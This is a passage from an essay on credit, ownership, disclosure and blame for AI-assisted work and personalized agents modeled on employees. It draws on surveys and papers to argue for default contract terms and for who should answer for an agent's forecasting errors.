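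Control seems to matter at least as much as voice in whether people feel that AI-assisted work is their own. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one AI-assisted task that felt like their own and one that did not. They received 64 usable responses in August 2026, mostly from highly educated heavy users of AI, so the results are suggestive at best. People tended to disown work they had only approved. One was "in the loop" but "wasn't in charge". Some who had taught a model their style still felt the work was theirs, but others found that the model still missed their point of view.

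Respondents could also feel strong ownership of work they could not have done alone, such as illustrations for a children's book they had written. For the task they felt they owned, only 42 percent were sure they could have done it without AI, compared with 63 percent for the task they disowned. An employee who designs an agent and directs its work may therefore feel that the result is hers, while one whose emails were used to build it without her involvement may feel only that someone is imitating her.

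### What these findings can settle

Evidence about credit and ownership helps predict what people expect. If the public thinks a person whose writing shaped a model deserves credit, a company that sells the output without mentioning her risks a dispute with her and perhaps with its clients. Expectations differ by country, however, and the small effect in China is a reason not to apply one policy everywhere.

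Draxler and colleagues' results suggest that publishing forms should offer "written with AI" as an option rather than rely on people to volunteer it. Wei and colleagues found that people's willingness to disclose AI use depended more on their workplace and fear of losing credit than on whether they were proud of the work. A label that explains what the AI did would probably get more honest answers than a yes-or-no question, because people worry that "AI-generated" will hide their own contribution.

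Legislators and industry bodies could use such evidence to write default contract terms, which apply when an agreement is silent on a point. One sensible default is that an employment contract that never mentions AI does not allow the employer to present an agent's work as the employee's own. A default share of income would need better evidence, because no experiment has tested what people think an employer should pay. The parties can agree to different terms, so a mistaken default does less harm than a mistaken mandatory rule.

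The evidence does not support a claim to legal ownership. Earp and colleagues suggest that authorship and intellectual property rights may be easier to claim with a personalized model, because recognition of those rights depends on skill and labour. In the United States, however, effort alone does not earn copyright, and the Copyright Office focuses on who controlled the expression in the particular text. A court will not award Ines ownership of a briefing just because most people think she deserves it. Surveys can count as evidence in a false endorsement case, but winning one would not make her the owner of the text.

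### Answering for mistakes

If the person modelled wants a share of the credit and the money, it seems fair to ask whether she should also share the blame. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) notes that platforms already give their customers both the output and the responsibility for it.

That bargain is reasonable for someone who runs an agent modeled on herself, because she can check each answer or switch the agent off. An analyst whose employer runs her agent may receive a tenth of the income without choosing the subjects or seeing the text. She is more like a shareholder, who can lose money when a company makes a mistake but does not have to compensate the people it harmed. If the employer refunds a client's $5,000, it would be fair for her to give back her $500 share. It would be unfair to make her pay for the client's trading losses, because she did not make the decisions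 behind them.

Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, argues that knowing who contributed what does not show who should answer for the result, and that someone must understand each important judgment, endorse it and be responsible for correcting it. Ye's example is a scientist reviewing a colleague's paper. It may not matter that an AI system first suggested an objection if the reviewer has checked it and can defend it, but it matters a lot if the reviewer submits an objection they cannot explain.

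The same test applies to an agent's forecasts. If Ines reads a briefing, has time to check it and approves it, she should be willing to defend its reasoning, though her employer should still pay for any damage. If 20 briefings reach her an hour before they go out, her approval means little. Ye uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame falls on the nearest human, even one with little control, and an analyst whose name is on the product is an obvious target.

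The case is harder when the agent repeats a mistake that Ines herself used to make. Earp and colleagues suggest that some people may blame the user of a personalized model more because its errors could come from that person's past work. If Ines had underestimated winter demand for years, her agent might do the same for every client. She deserves some criticism for the original error, but the employer chose to copy her reports without checking them and to sell the results more widely than she ever did. The employer can look up which report the agent used if the reports are in a document store, but with an adapter it usually cannot tell her old mistake from a new one introduced by the model, and it should not assume that the mistake was hers. If she has left and no longer sees the briefings or earns anything from them, the employer alone should answer for them, and she should be free to tell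 clients that a forecast was not hers.
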